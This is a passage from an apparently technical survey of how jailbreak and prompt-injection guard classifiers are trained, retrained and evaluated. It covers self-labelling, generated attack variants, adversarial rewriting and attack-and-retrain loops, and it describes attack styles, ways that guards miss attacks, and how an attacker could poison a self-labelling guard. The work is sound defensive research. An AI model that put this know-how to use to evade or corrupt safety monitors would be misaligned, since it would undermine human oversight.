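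The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained it every week on all the data so far, using either correct labels or the detector's own verdicts on the new prompts. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector without retraining caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and both retrained versions caught 99.7%.

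This suggests that a guard can stay up to date without human labels after the first month. Further experiments in the same paper show how much this depends on the first month. The table gives the share of jailbreaks detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector and initial labelled data | Retraining | Never retrained | Self-labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, one month | Weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
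| Llama 3B, one week | Weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3B, one week | Monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3B, one week | Every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| TinyLlama, one month | Weekly | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3B with only the final layer trained, one month | Weekly | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In four of the six rows, the detector that retrained on its own labels did slightly worse than the fixed detector, which never retrained. Those small losses may be noise, because the researchers ran most of these experiments only once and the fixed detector's result varied by about two percentage points over repeated runs. Correct labels had a more consistent advantage, with a detection rate at least two percentage points higher than self-labels in every row except the top one.

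Self-labelling also changes which examples are worth using. Markov and colleagues sought out texts their model was uncertain about because human labels for those texts are especially informative. When Piet and colleagues retrained on only the most uncertain half of the self-labelled data, detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. A detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is least certain about.

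The main result probably also depends on repetition. The 3,000 sampled jailbreaks come from 76 templates, so each template appears about 39 times on average, each time with a different request. Removing exact duplicates removes none of these copies. A detector that catches a new template one week will therefore be tested on much the same wording in later weeks, after the correctly labeled example has been added to its training data. Popular jailbreaks spread in a similar way, but the repetition makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar attacks. Developers who test on later traffic should report results separately for templates that did not appear in training.

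Piet and colleagues tested two unfamiliar kinds of attack, GCG and AutoDAN, both of which optimise their prompts automatically. The self-trained detector caught only 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts.

### Turning one observed attack into a thousand

If a developer retrains a guard on a new jailbreak only after many people have used it, the retraining may come too late. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how much protection a developer can get from a single example. They gave Llama 3.1 70B one observed jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 variants for each of six strategies and fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these and an equal number of harmless prompts.

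The strategies included ciphers, fictional framing, and conversations that escalate over several turns. The researchers tested the retrained guard on new requests that used the same strategies and on altered versions of the strategies. For example, they trained the guard on messages in two simple codes and tested it on Morse code. When placed in front of three language models, the retrained guard reduced the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for the altered ones.

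The generated variants account for much of this improvement. When the researchers trained on copies of the single observed example instead, the average ASR across both test sets was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 generated attempts per strategy. They also tried four alternatives to fine-tuning, including text-matching rules written by a language model. The rules worked well against the original strategies but much less well against altered ones, probably because they depended on particular wording.

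Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts increased only slightly, but the researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because the guard had trained on other WildChat prompts. Some generated variants also failed the requirement to preserve the original intent. In one case, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for a bomb but wrote a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency.

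The method starts only after someone notices a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower or more expensive check can find harmful replies after the system has sent them. Relying on later detection is reasonable where a single harmful reply does little damage or an attacker needs many of them, but it offers no protection where one reply is enough to cause serious harm. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, and the researchers left the study of attackers who know about the method for future work.

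### Learning from unfamiliar prompts

Instead of waiting for a harmful reply, a developer can look for prompts that differ from the guard's training data. Yang, Fu and colleagues, in *AdaptiveGuard*, developed such a system with Transurban, a toll-road company that uses a language model for customer service. Their guard is a 137-million-parameter GPT-2 model that turns each prompt $x$ into a vector $f(x)$. It measures how far this vector lies from the guard's typical safe and unsafe training prompts:

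$$d(x)=\min_{c\,\in\,\{\text{safe},\,\text{unsafe}\}}\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average vector for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. A difference counts for more in a direction where training prompts vary little. The system treats a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance is greater than that of 99% of training prompts.

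The researchers tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, some harmful but plainly worded. The system identified 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of the prompts it marked were jailbreaks, for an F1 score of 96.1%. They then updated the guard with one detected jailbreak at a time. The guard needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new attack type, while Llama Guard needed four. The updated guard's F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

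These results are less encouraging for real traffic, where jailbreaks are rare. The reported figures imply that the system marked about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. In 100,000 prompts with 100 attacks (an invented but plausible mix), it would mark about 95 attacks and 3,500 ordinary prompts. The experiment used only true jailbreaks for the updates, so it doesn't show what would happen if the guard were also updated on the ordinary prompts that the system marked.

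An unfamiliar prompt may also be harmless. One of the ten attack types translated harmful requests into Zulu, and the guard learned to block the results. The researchers did not test harmless questions in Zulu, so a guard that blocked everything in the language would get the same perfect score as one that recognised harmful requests in it. Encoded text and program code raise the same problem. Before each update, a developer would need people to label the unfamiliar prompts and, as with altered spelling, harmless examples in the same form as the attacks.

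### Attacks that nobody noticed

All these methods learn from attacks that a person or system has already detected. *WildTeaming at Scale* kept only prompts from conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged, and only if Llama Guard judged a test reply harmful. The researchers reduced this limitation by including conversations in which only the reply was flagged, but attacks that these systems missed still could not enter the dataset. Yang and colleagues updated their guard only with jailbreaks that it had already marked as unfamiliar. A guard trained on such data can improve greatly against known attacks and remain just as weak against attacks missing from its data.

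Self-labelling can make the problem worse. Suppose a guard gives a new jailbreak a score of 0.02. The jailbreak enters the training data labelled "safe", and retraining lowers its score further. If the developer then tests the guard on the same self-labelled traffic, the missed attack counts as a harmless prompt correctly let through, so measured recall stays high even as real recall falls.

The self-trained detector's results on GCG and AutoDAN suggest how large this effect could be. If those attacks had appeared in its traffic, around nine in ten would have entered its training data as harmless. Piet and colleagues did not retrain the detector on them, so nobody knows how quickly the error would have grown. They also assumed attackers do not know about the detector. An attacker who knew it learned from its own labels could submit a successful jailbreak repeatedly to reinforce the wrong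 label.

Human review of random samples is the most direct remedy, because the choice of prompts doesn't depend on any detector. However, reviewers have to read many prompts to find a rare attack. If an undetected attack makes up a fraction $p$ of traffic, a random sample of $n$ prompts contains at least one example with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. A sample of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including an attack that occurs once in 10,000. A reviewer would have to read about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and would still have to recognise it.

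A second detector can narrow the search if it relies on different evidence. Piet and colleagues built one that judges a jailbreak by its effect. When a reply appears harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries. The system then adds the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a language model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system counts the prompt as a jailbreak. This detector caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts, four to five times as many as the self-trained guard.

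The method misses jailbreaks written for a single request. It also never examines a prompt if the moderation service finds nothing harmful in the reply, which could easily happen when the reply is in code. On the main dataset it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, which is too many for fully automatic labelling when attacks are rare. The researchers suggest that analysts review the prompts it flags and add confirmed attacks to the guard's training data.

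Bounties pay people to search for attacks, so they can reveal ones that have not yet appeared in any log. To find a guard's weaknesses, the programme has to reward attacks on the guard itself, as Anthropic has done with its classifiers. 0DIN collects reports of attacks on language models, and some of those attacks may never have been tried against a guard like SusFactor. Reopening a bounty after each retraining would also show whether attackers could get around the new version. Piet and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, Silverstein and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all tested their guards on attacks that nobody had adapted to the retrained version.

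## Writing adversarial training prompts from known attack styles

Logs and bounties rarely contain enough attacks to cover every topic in a guard's policy, so many developers have a language model rewrite thousands of other requests in known attack styles. In static augmentation, they do this once, before training. The new prompts are cheap to generate, but rewriting can change what a prompt asks for, and the guard may learn the writing patterns of the model that rewrote it.

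### From a plain request to a labelled rewrite

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, describe each stage of this work in detail. Their guard, WildGuard, is a 7-billion-parameter model that judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The training part of their dataset, WildGuardMix, has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. The process has six steps:

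1. Choose plain source prompts. Rao and colleagues divided 13 kinds of harm into narrower topics and had GPT-4 write requests about each. GPT-4 also wrote harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as one about the safest way to strike a match, and acceptable questions on sensitive subjects.
2. Choose attack styles. They sampled two to seven tactics per prompt from those that WildTeaming had extracted from chat logs.
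3. Have a language model rewrite each request using the sampled tactics. They did this for harmless requests as well as harmful ones.
4. Check that each rewrite preserves the intent of its source.
5. Assign labels. GPT-4 labelled the prompts that came with responses, and the researchers recategorised items whose labels didn't match the intended ones. In a sample of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of the prompt labels.
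6. Set the mixture, which is the number of prompts of each kind.

The mix of safe and unsafe training examples also affects how strict the guard becomes. Qwen3Guard's developers started with equal numbers of each, then doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the model then changed its verdict on some borderline test prompts from unsafe to safe. A developer who adds only harmful rewrites, by the thousands, would probably get a stricter guard, even if it became no better at recognizing disguised requests.

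### One topic in four versions

The synthetic prompts in WildGuardMix are either plain or disguised, and either harmful or harmless. The table shows all four combinations for one invented topic, online reviews of a café. The last column gives the number of synthetic prompts of each kind in the real training set.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Label | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmless | A café owner asks how to report a fake review | Safe | 6,017 |
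| Plain, harmful | A café owner asks for twenty fake reviews accusing a rival of food poisoning | Unsafe | 16,513 |
| Disguised, harmless | A detective story in which a character needs to know how to report a fake review | Safe | 15,750 |
| Disguised, harmful | The same story, but the character needs the twenty fake reviews | Unsafe | 15,778 |

If the third row were missing, detective stories would appear in training only with harmful requests. The guard could then get those examples right by flagging the story and ignoring the request inside it. Because the two disguised rows appear in nearly equal numbers, the story gives no information about the label. Rao and colleagues also drew the tactics for both rows from the same pool, so no tactic should be much more common under one label than the other.

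The plain prompts are less balanced, with 73% of them harmful. The training set also contains 11,379 prompts from human annotators and real chats, most of them harmless. If these count as plain, the harmful share falls to about 58%.

### What the disguised prompts added to WildGuard

Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard on 1,725 synthetic prompts with responses that three people had labelled. Its F1 score on the disguised prompts was 85.5, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4, 74.5 for the best earlier open guard and 46.1 for Llama Guard 2. They then removed one source of training data at a time and retrained the guard. The figures are F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts.

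| Training data | Disguised test prompts | All test prompts | Average of five public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 85.5 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| Without synthetic disguised prompts | 77.1 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Without synthetic plain prompts | 85.7 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| Without real user prompts | 84.6 | 88.7 | 83.9 |
| Without annotators' prompts | 84.5 | 86.8 | 84.8 |

Removing the disguised prompts lowered the score on disguised test prompts by 8.4 points, far more than any other removal. It also cut the training set by nearly half, so part of the loss could come from having less data. But removing the synthetic plain prompts cut the set by over a third and did not lower that score. The content of the disguised prompts therefore seems to matter more than their number. Because the experiment removed harmful and harmless disguised prompts together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

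The same process produced the disguised prompts in the training and test sets, so the 8.4-point gain measures how well the guard learned that process. Training on the disguised prompts added only 1.5 points on the public benchmarks. Those benchmarks are also a poor test of unfamiliar attacks because, as Rao and colleagues note, they contain few adversarial prompts.

WildGuard also did very well in front of the chat model Tulu 2, reducing the attack success rate on 2,000 disguised harmful prompts from 79.8% to 2.4%. The system refused only one of 250 disguised harmless prompts. But these prompts came from WildJailbreak, which was also made with WildTeaming's rewriting method. They were fixed in advance, and nobody revised the ones WildGuard blocked.

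### Adversarial Prompt Shield and the 60% claim

An earlier project used random noise in place of written disguises. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023), in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, wanted a guard that could withstand suffixes optimised by GCG. Generating GCG suffixes for a whole training set would have taken too much computing power, so they copied their training conversations, added random words or punctuation to the end of each copy, and kept the original label. They added noise to both safe and unsafe conversations so that its presence did not reveal the label. They used the resulting data, called Bot Adversarial Noisy Dialogue (BAND), to train Adversarial Prompt Shield, an encoder with 66 million parameters.

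The table shows the ASR against three chat models for GCG suffixes added to requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| System | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90.8% | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| Guard trained without noise | 67.0% | 51.7% | 43.5% |
| Guard trained with 10 random words | 61.3% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| Guard trained with 10 words and punctuation marks | 48.5% | 38.5% | 26.3% |
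| Guard trained with 20 words and punctuation marks | 40.0% | 28.0% | 24.8% |

Kim and colleagues reported that their guard could lower the ASR by "up to 60%". That figure refers to Falcon, whose ASR fell by about 60 percentage points, from 88.7% with no guard to 28.0% with the best one. The guard trained without noise reduced the rate to 51.7%, so noise accounts for less than 24 of those points. With the best guard, between a quarter and two-fifths of the attacks still worked.

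Training with noise also made the guard worse at detecting plain harmful requests. Without a suffix, 9.6% of the AdvBench requests succeeded against Falcon when the guard was trained without noise, and 22.0% succeeded when it was trained with noise of 20 words and punctuation marks. Adding a GCG suffix raised the 22.0% only to 28.0%. The GCG suffixes were optimised only against the chat models, so the test doesn't show how the guard would perform if suffixes were optimised against it as well.

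The published successor, *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2024), added a faster imitation of GCG to the training. GCG normally changes one token at a time over many rounds. The imitation replaces all 20 tokens at once, choosing replacements from a shortlist based on gradients, and keeps the best seven of 256 candidates. This takes about two seconds per suffix, compared with one to two minutes for GCG. The guard let through at most 1.9% of GCG attacks when trained with random suffixes, and none when trained with the imitation suffixes.

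The largest reduction reported in the new version is 44.9 percentage points. This is less than in 2023, even though the guard blocked everything, because fewer attacks counted as successes without a guard. Vicuna's unguarded ASR was 25.0%, down from 90.8%. The 2023 test counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, while the 2024 test used a trained classifier to judge replies. This change probably explains most of the difference, and it means the two headline figures are not comparable.

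The ASR of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both the 2024 training data and the attack test included AdvBench requests, and Kim and colleagues do not describe how they kept the two sets separate. Only AdvBench requests, which are all harmful, received the imitation suffixes, so the guard could have learned to flag the suffix itself or the style of AdvBench. A false positive rate for harmless prompts with optimised suffixes would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but they do not report one. They acknowledge that their data covers only suffixes, and suggest placing noise elsewhere in the prompt.

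### How newer guards use written examples

Qwen3Guard's training set has 1.19 million samples, more than ten times as many as WildGuardMix. Of these, 41% are prompts and the rest are responses. Its developers collected example prompts for each category of harm and had language models write more, often around a given keyword. They also created pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with almost the same wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not treat "how to make" as a sign of harm. The disguised harmless prompts in WildGuardMix similarly discourage a guard from treating a whole attack style as a sign of harm.

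The developers labelled the data by combining votes from several Qwen models, and the combined labels had an F1 score above 0.9 on a set that people had labelled. They then split the data in half and used models trained on each half to correct labels in the other. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists "jailbreak" as one of the guard's categories for prompts, but its account of data collection doesn't mention rewriting requests with jailbreak tactics. On WildGuard's test set, the largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 score of 88.9 in strict mode, the same as WildGuard. The report gives no separate score for disguised prompts, so the two guards could still differ on those.

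Other developers, such as SusFactor's, reuse published rewrites from WildJailbreak. This saves work but spreads one generator's habits to more guards.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) uses prompt injections to attack AI agents that work with services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. An attacking model writes a new injection for each run, based on the format of the service's data, and can revise it if it fails. Dingeto and Leeney used 660 attacks from these runs and 3,070 harmless tool responses to build AgentRedGuard, a 142-million-parameter encoder that checks what a service returns before the agent reads it. This is still static augmentation for the guard, because the attacking model adapted its injections to the agents and never to the guard.

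### Recall on attack types left out of training

AgentRedGuard's attacks are of three main types, which plant a link in the agent's reply to the user, change a message's recipient, or change a message's content. To find out whether the guard had learned anything general, Dingeto and Leeney trained three more versions, each without one of these types, and tested each version on the type left out. The last column shows the full guard's recall on attacks from four services absent from its training data.

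| Attack type | Attacks of this type | Recall when left out of training | Recall when included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted link | 146 | 87.0% | 100% of 23 |
| Changed content | 176 | 88.6% | 100% of 34 |
| Changed recipient | 338 | 81.7% | 98.7% of 76 |

The guards missed between 11% and 18% of attacks of a type they had never seen, while the full guard missed less than 1% across all three types. The two columns come from different test sets, so the comparison is approximate. Dingeto and Leeney also don't report false positive rates for the three extra versions, and a version that flagged more prompts of every kind would catch more unfamiliar attacks.

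Recall was lowest for changed recipients. These attacks may be harder to recognise, since they include the only attack the full guard missed. But they also make up just over half of the 660 attacks, so the version trained without them had far fewer examples to learn from. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to train all three versions on the same number of attacks.

The guard must have learned something that the three types share. Dingeto and Leeney attribute the result to common surface features, such as notes that imitate audit logs, official-sounding domain names and links in a particular format. Those features could be typical of this kind of attack in general, or of the two Claude models that wrote every attack in the training set. Recall was 85.5% on attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 99.2% for the full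 guard on attacks written by the Claude models. Recall fell by roughly 9 to 18 percentage points when either the attack type or the writer was new. No test changed both at once, although a real attacker easily could.

Transfer was much worse between less similar kinds of attack. AgentRedGuard caught 132 of 133 injections, WildGuard caught two of them, and Prompt Guard 2 caught none. Many of these injections ask for something ordinary, such as sending a summary to a different address, with no harmful topic and no command to ignore earlier instructions, so they contain little of what WildGuard and Prompt Guard 2 learned to detect.

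The results for Adversarial Prompt Shield fit the same pattern. The more closely the guard's training noise resembled GCG suffixes, which are 20 tokens long and usually contain punctuation, the better it resisted them. Training on known attack styles seems to help mainly against attacks that share visible features with the training examples.

AgentRedGuard also reduced the ASR against three agents from about 87% to about 11%. Dingeto and Leeney ran the same attacks with and without the guard, so the attacker had no chance to drop the features the guard relies on.

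### Rewrites that lose the harmful request

A model that disguises a harmful request may soften it or drop it entirely, as happened to the bomb request in one of Peng and colleagues' generated variants. In the café example, the detective might end up complaining about fake reviews without asking for any. If the prompt keeps its "unsafe" label, the guard learns to flag detective stories.

AgentRedBench shows how common labelling errors can be when labels are based on an example's source and nobody checks its content. If Dingeto and Leeney had labelled every tool response in an attacked run as an attack, between a quarter and a half of their attack examples would have been error messages or short confirmations with no injection. The guard would have learned to flag the format of the simulated services' output. They therefore counted a response as an attack only if it came from the service carrying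 the injection and was longer than 120 characters. This rule is easy to apply but crude, because it would label a short injection as harmless in the training data.

A developer can check each rewritten prompt by asking a person or model that sees neither the source nor the intended label what the prompt requests. If the answer doesn't match the source, the developer should relabel or discard the rewrite. Sorting the failures by tactic would show which tactics most often fail to preserve the original request. Rewrites of harmless prompts need the same check, since a tactic can add something harmful that was not in the source.

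These checks will miss some errors. WildGuardMix's audit found 92% agreement on prompt labels, and if the 8% disagreement rate applied evenly, it would affect about 1,260 of the disguised harmful prompts. The rate for disguised prompts is probably higher, because GPT-4's F1 score on the human-labelled test set was 93.4 for plain prompts but only 81.6 for disguised ones. Disguises written to fool a guard also make prompts harder for the labelling model to classify. Checking whether a known request has survived the rewrite may be easier for that model than judging a disguised prompt from scratch.

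People disagree about these labels too. The three annotators for WildGuard's test set had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 on whether prompts were harmful, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disputed labels therefore come from unclear policy, and a better rewriting process wouldn't resolve them.

### When the generator's style becomes the cue

If one language model writes all the harmful training prompts and the harmless ones come from chat logs, the guard can separate them by typical openings, sentence length or tidy punctuation. It will score well on a test set from the same two sources, because those prompts differ in the same ways.

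Dingeto and Leeney found a problem of this kind in an early guard design that read the user's request together with the tool's response. On held-out data, the guard caught every attack and had no false positives. They then swapped the requests between attacked and harmless runs. The guard flagged 80% of harmless responses when the request came from an attacked run, and caught only 60% of attacks when the request came from a harmless run. It was largely recognising which type of run the request came from. Adding swapped pairs with correct labels to the training data fixed this, but the guard then ignored the request. The released version reads only the tool's response.

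WildGuardMix reduces this risk by applying the same tactics and rewriting method to harmful and harmless prompts. Some differences may remain, because GPT-4 wrote the harmful and harmless source prompts from different instructions, and a rewrite can preserve traces of its source. To look for such cues, a developer can swap the disguises between harmful and harmless requests and check that the guard's verdict depends on the request, not the disguise. A developer can also keep all the prompts from one generator out of training, then measure recall and false positives on them. A guard that relies on style will flag harmless prompts written in the familiar style and miss harmful ones that an attacker writes by hand or with a different model.

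## Running an attack-and-retrain loop

Adversarial prompts written before training cannot target the mistakes that a guard makes after training. In each round of an attack-and-retrain loop, the developer therefore finds prompts that fool the current guard, trains the guard on them with the correct labels, and attacks the new version. In the best-documented case, this raised scores on fixed tests more than training on a single batch of prompts did, but the retrained guard did much worse on kinds of attack that the loop had never tried.

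### From human attackers to trained ones

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) applied the idea to a classifier that detects offensive messages in conversations. People tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would let through. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that succeeded and repeated the process. Existing classifiers already caught profanity, so the successful messages contained less of it. They relied instead on figurative language, negation, or facts about the world that a reader needs to know to see the insult. Classifiers trained on these examples were more robust to attack.

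People are useful attackers because they can also judge whether a message is still offensive, which makes the labels fairly reliable. But they are slow, and a chatbot's guard has to cover far more topics and tricks than an insult detector. Later projects used a language model as the attacker instead. DuoGuard, for example, trains multilingual guards in a two-player game using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it the right answers. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, count DuoGuard among the work most similar to the automated attacker they built at OpenAI, but note that DuoGuard's defender is only a classifier, while theirs is a general language model.

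An attack-and-retrain loop is simpler to run for a classifier than for a general model. Each training example needs only a prompt and its true label, and including harmless prompts in the training data discourages the guard from flagging everything. With a general model, the developer must also check that the model finished the user's task, because otherwise it could resist every attack by refusing to do anything.

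### Why a fixed set of attacks loses its value

Research on image classifiers shows why the search for attacks has to continue during training. Mądry and colleagues found that a classifier trained on images from a fast, one-step attack could learn to resist that attack and still fail against one that took many small steps. Classifiers held up much better when the researchers trained them on images from the many-step attack and recalculated those images for the current network throughout training.

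This is because the worst rewrite of a prompt depends on the guard's current parameters. The table shows an invented example of one harmful request in three disguises. Each number is the probability the guard assigns to "unsafe", the correct label.

| Version of the guard | Detective story | Translation exercise | Comment in a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After training on the story | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
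| After training on the translation exercise too | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The detective story is the worst case at first, but after one round its loss is only about 0.05, so training on it further would teach the guard almost nothing. A developer with a fixed set of detective stories would see excellent results and could keep training without much improving how the guard handles the other disguises. A loop that searches again after each round finds the translation exercise, which has a loss of about 1.05, and then the program comment.

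However, if the search never tries program comments, the guard may remain weak against them no matter how many rounds are run. Similarly, training on the worst small change to each pixel of an image does not guarantee robustness to rotation.

### One round of DARWIN-Guard's training

DARWIN-Guard, which Qi and colleagues released in July 2026, is the most fully described recent guard trained in this way. They started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and trained it for 20 rounds. Each round has five steps:

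1. The system draws plain harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake.
2. The attacker, DARWIN-Attack, disguises each prompt. It tries up to 20 disguises and stops when the current guard gives the wrong label.
3. A separate language model, Gemma 4, compares each rewrite with its source. It discards rewrites that change the task, become vague, add a new goal or no longer deserve the original label.
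4. Each remaining rewrite receives the label of its source.
5. The guard trains once on 500 examples, and the next round starts from the new version.

The 500 examples consist of 25 harmful and 225 harmless disguised prompts, plus the same numbers of undisguised ones, so harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones nine to one. Qi and colleagues take the labels from the source prompts, not from the guard's verdicts, so training cannot reinforce the guard's own mistakes as it could with Piet and colleagues' self-labelling detector.

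The training objective in round $t$ has two parts:

$$J_t(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(G_\theta(\tilde{x}_t),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(G_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $y$ is its label, and $\tilde{x}_t$ is the disguised version that the attacker found against the guard from round $t-1$. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the original prompts count. The two models are coupled because the attacker chooses $\tilde{x}_t$ based on the previous guard, and the next guard depends on that choice.

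Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.10 for a disguised harmful prompt and 0.98 for the plain version. With $\lambda=1$, the total loss is about 2.32. If an update changes them to 0.70 and 0.60, the total falls to 0.87, even though the guard has become much worse at recognising the plain request. The second term penalises this damage but doesn't rule it out, so a developer still has to test plain prompts separately.

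Only 500 of the run's 10,000 examples are disguised harmful prompts, compared with 15,778 in WildGuardMix. DARWIN-Attack ends with 200 disguise strategies, so the guard would see two or three harmful examples of each if they were spread evenly. With 32 examples per update, each round changes the guard's parameters only about 16 times before the attacker searches again. The attacks therefore keep targeting the guard's current weaknesses, which may explain how so few examples can have a noticeable effect.

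### How DARWIN-Attack chooses its disguises

DARWIN-Attack begins with 50 strategies, which are reusable ways to disguise a request. It finds more in technical documents, online discussions and safety reports. It also creates new ones by combining successful strategies or altering them, for instance by changing the narrator or the format. It removes near-duplicates and tests the rest on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, keeping only new strategies that succeed on at least 80% of a fixed set of harmful requests.

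When the attacker chains strategies, it records which ones have worked after which others and uses this record to choose the next. With 200 strategies, each possible follow-up starts with a 0.5% chance of being chosen. Under the settings that Qi and colleagues report, one success raises a follow-up's chance to about 9.5%, while one failure hardly changes it. The attacker also analyses refusals and revises the prompt.

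The attacker thus adapts to the guard mainly by selecting and combining strategies, but a small chat model with 7 billion parameters, not the guard, determines which strategies are available. A disguise that fools the guard every time never enters the pool if it works on the chat model only half the time. This leaves a gap when the guard protects a stronger model, which may easily understand some disguises that are too complicated for the small one.

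### Label errors accumulate as the guard improves

Checking labels matters more here than in static augmentation because the loop searches for the guard's mistakes. DARWIN-Attack looks for a disguised harmful prompt that the guard calls "safe". If a rewrite has accidentally lost its harmful request, the guard is right to call it safe, but the search will still pick it out along with the real attacks.

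The share of bad examples grows as the guard gets better. The figures below rest on three invented assumptions: 5% of all rewrites lose the harmful request, the guard correctly passes all of these, and a filter removes 90% of them while keeping every real attack.

| Real attacks the guard misses | Share of apparent successes that are harmless, unfiltered | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 3% |
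| 5% | 51% | 10% |
| 1% | 84% | 34% |

With the same attacker and filter, the share of apparent successes that are labelling errors rises from about one in thirty in an early round to about one in three by the last. A developer who checks a sample of rewrites only in the first round could easily miss this increase.

When measuring attack success, Qi and colleagues use GPT-4o, a separate model from the training filter, to decide whether the original intent survives. They do not report how often the training filter is wrong in early and late rounds, which a developer would need to know to tell whether further rounds are doing more harm than good.

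Wallace and colleagues saw trained attackers exploit errors of this kind. In one of their tasks, the defending model had instructions never to output emojis or symbols. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grading program wrongly counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Their system uses programs and language models to reject invalid attacks, and gives the attacker no reward for them.

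### What the loop added on fixed benchmarks

DARWIN-Guard has an average unsafe recall of 95.0% on nine public benchmarks. Qi and colleagues also trained simpler versions of the guard for comparison. Static augmentation gave 89.6%, and two versions trained against fixed attackers reached 90.3% and 92.5%. The full loop was 5.4 percentage points better than static augmentation, but training against the better fixed attacker was enough to get more than half of that gain. The remaining 2.5 points came from using an attacker that kept developing, though the published settings list only one random seed, so some of that difference could be chance.

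The average also depends on which benchmarks it includes. ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN Guard*, the model card for the released guard, reports an average of 91.6% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 85.9% for Qwen3Guard. The card includes eight of the nine benchmarks behind the 95.0% figure, and DARWIN-Guard averages 93.7% on those eight. Even a perfect score on the ninth would raise that average to only 94.4%, so the 95.0% and 91.6% figures must come from different versions of the guard or different ways of running the tests. An operator who downloads the guard should expect results closer to the card's until someone measures it again.

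The individual results on ZJU-Safety's card also raise doubts about what the guard learned. The table shows unsafe recall on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard | DARWIN-Guard | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakV RedTeam 2K | 64.8% | 75.6% | 10.8 |
| Semantic Router jailbreak | 74.8% | 85.2% | 10.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 84.2% | 93.5% | 9.3 |
| XSTest | 92.0% | 99.5% | 7.5 |
| BeaverTails | 75.6% | 82.8% | 7.2 |
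| WildGuardTest | 84.8% | 90.2% | 5.4 |
| JailbreakHub | 80.4% | 83.2% | 2.8 |

The guard improved more on XSTest and BeaverTails, which consist largely of plainly worded questions, than on the real jailbreaks in JailbreakHub. If it had mainly learned to recognise disguised requests, the gains should be largest on jailbreaks and small on plain requests. The Semantic Router result fits that pattern, but part of the improvement is probably a general shift towards labelling more requests unsafe, or a closer match to the benchmarks' definitions of harm. JailbreakHub may understate the gain, since some of the prompts it marks as jailbreaks are harmless.

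A stricter guard isn't necessarily worse, but its extra recall comes from flagging more prompts overall, which can also increase false positives. Each round includes disguised harmless prompts to limit that increase, and whether they do so is a separate question.

### Newer attackers against older guards

To test whether the guard keeps up with its attacker, which fixed benchmarks cannot show, Qi and colleagues saved both models when the attacker had 50, 75, 100, 125, 150, 175 and 200 strategies. They then tested every saved attacker against every saved guard on the 400 requests in HarmBench, with up to 60 queries per request. An attack counted as successful only if the guard classified the prompt as safe and a judge confirmed that the prompt still asked for the same thing as the original request.

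Against the guard from the 50-strategy stage, the attacker with 150 strategies had an attack success rate of 84%. Qi and colleagues conclude that a guard which stops training soon falls behind. The result supports this, though a larger pool of strategies would help an attacker against almost any fixed target. Their attacker's success rate against GPT-5.5, which was not part of the loop, rose from 73.5% with 50 strategies to 86.2% with 150 and 92.5% with 200. The early guard's training seems to have given it little protection against strategies added later.

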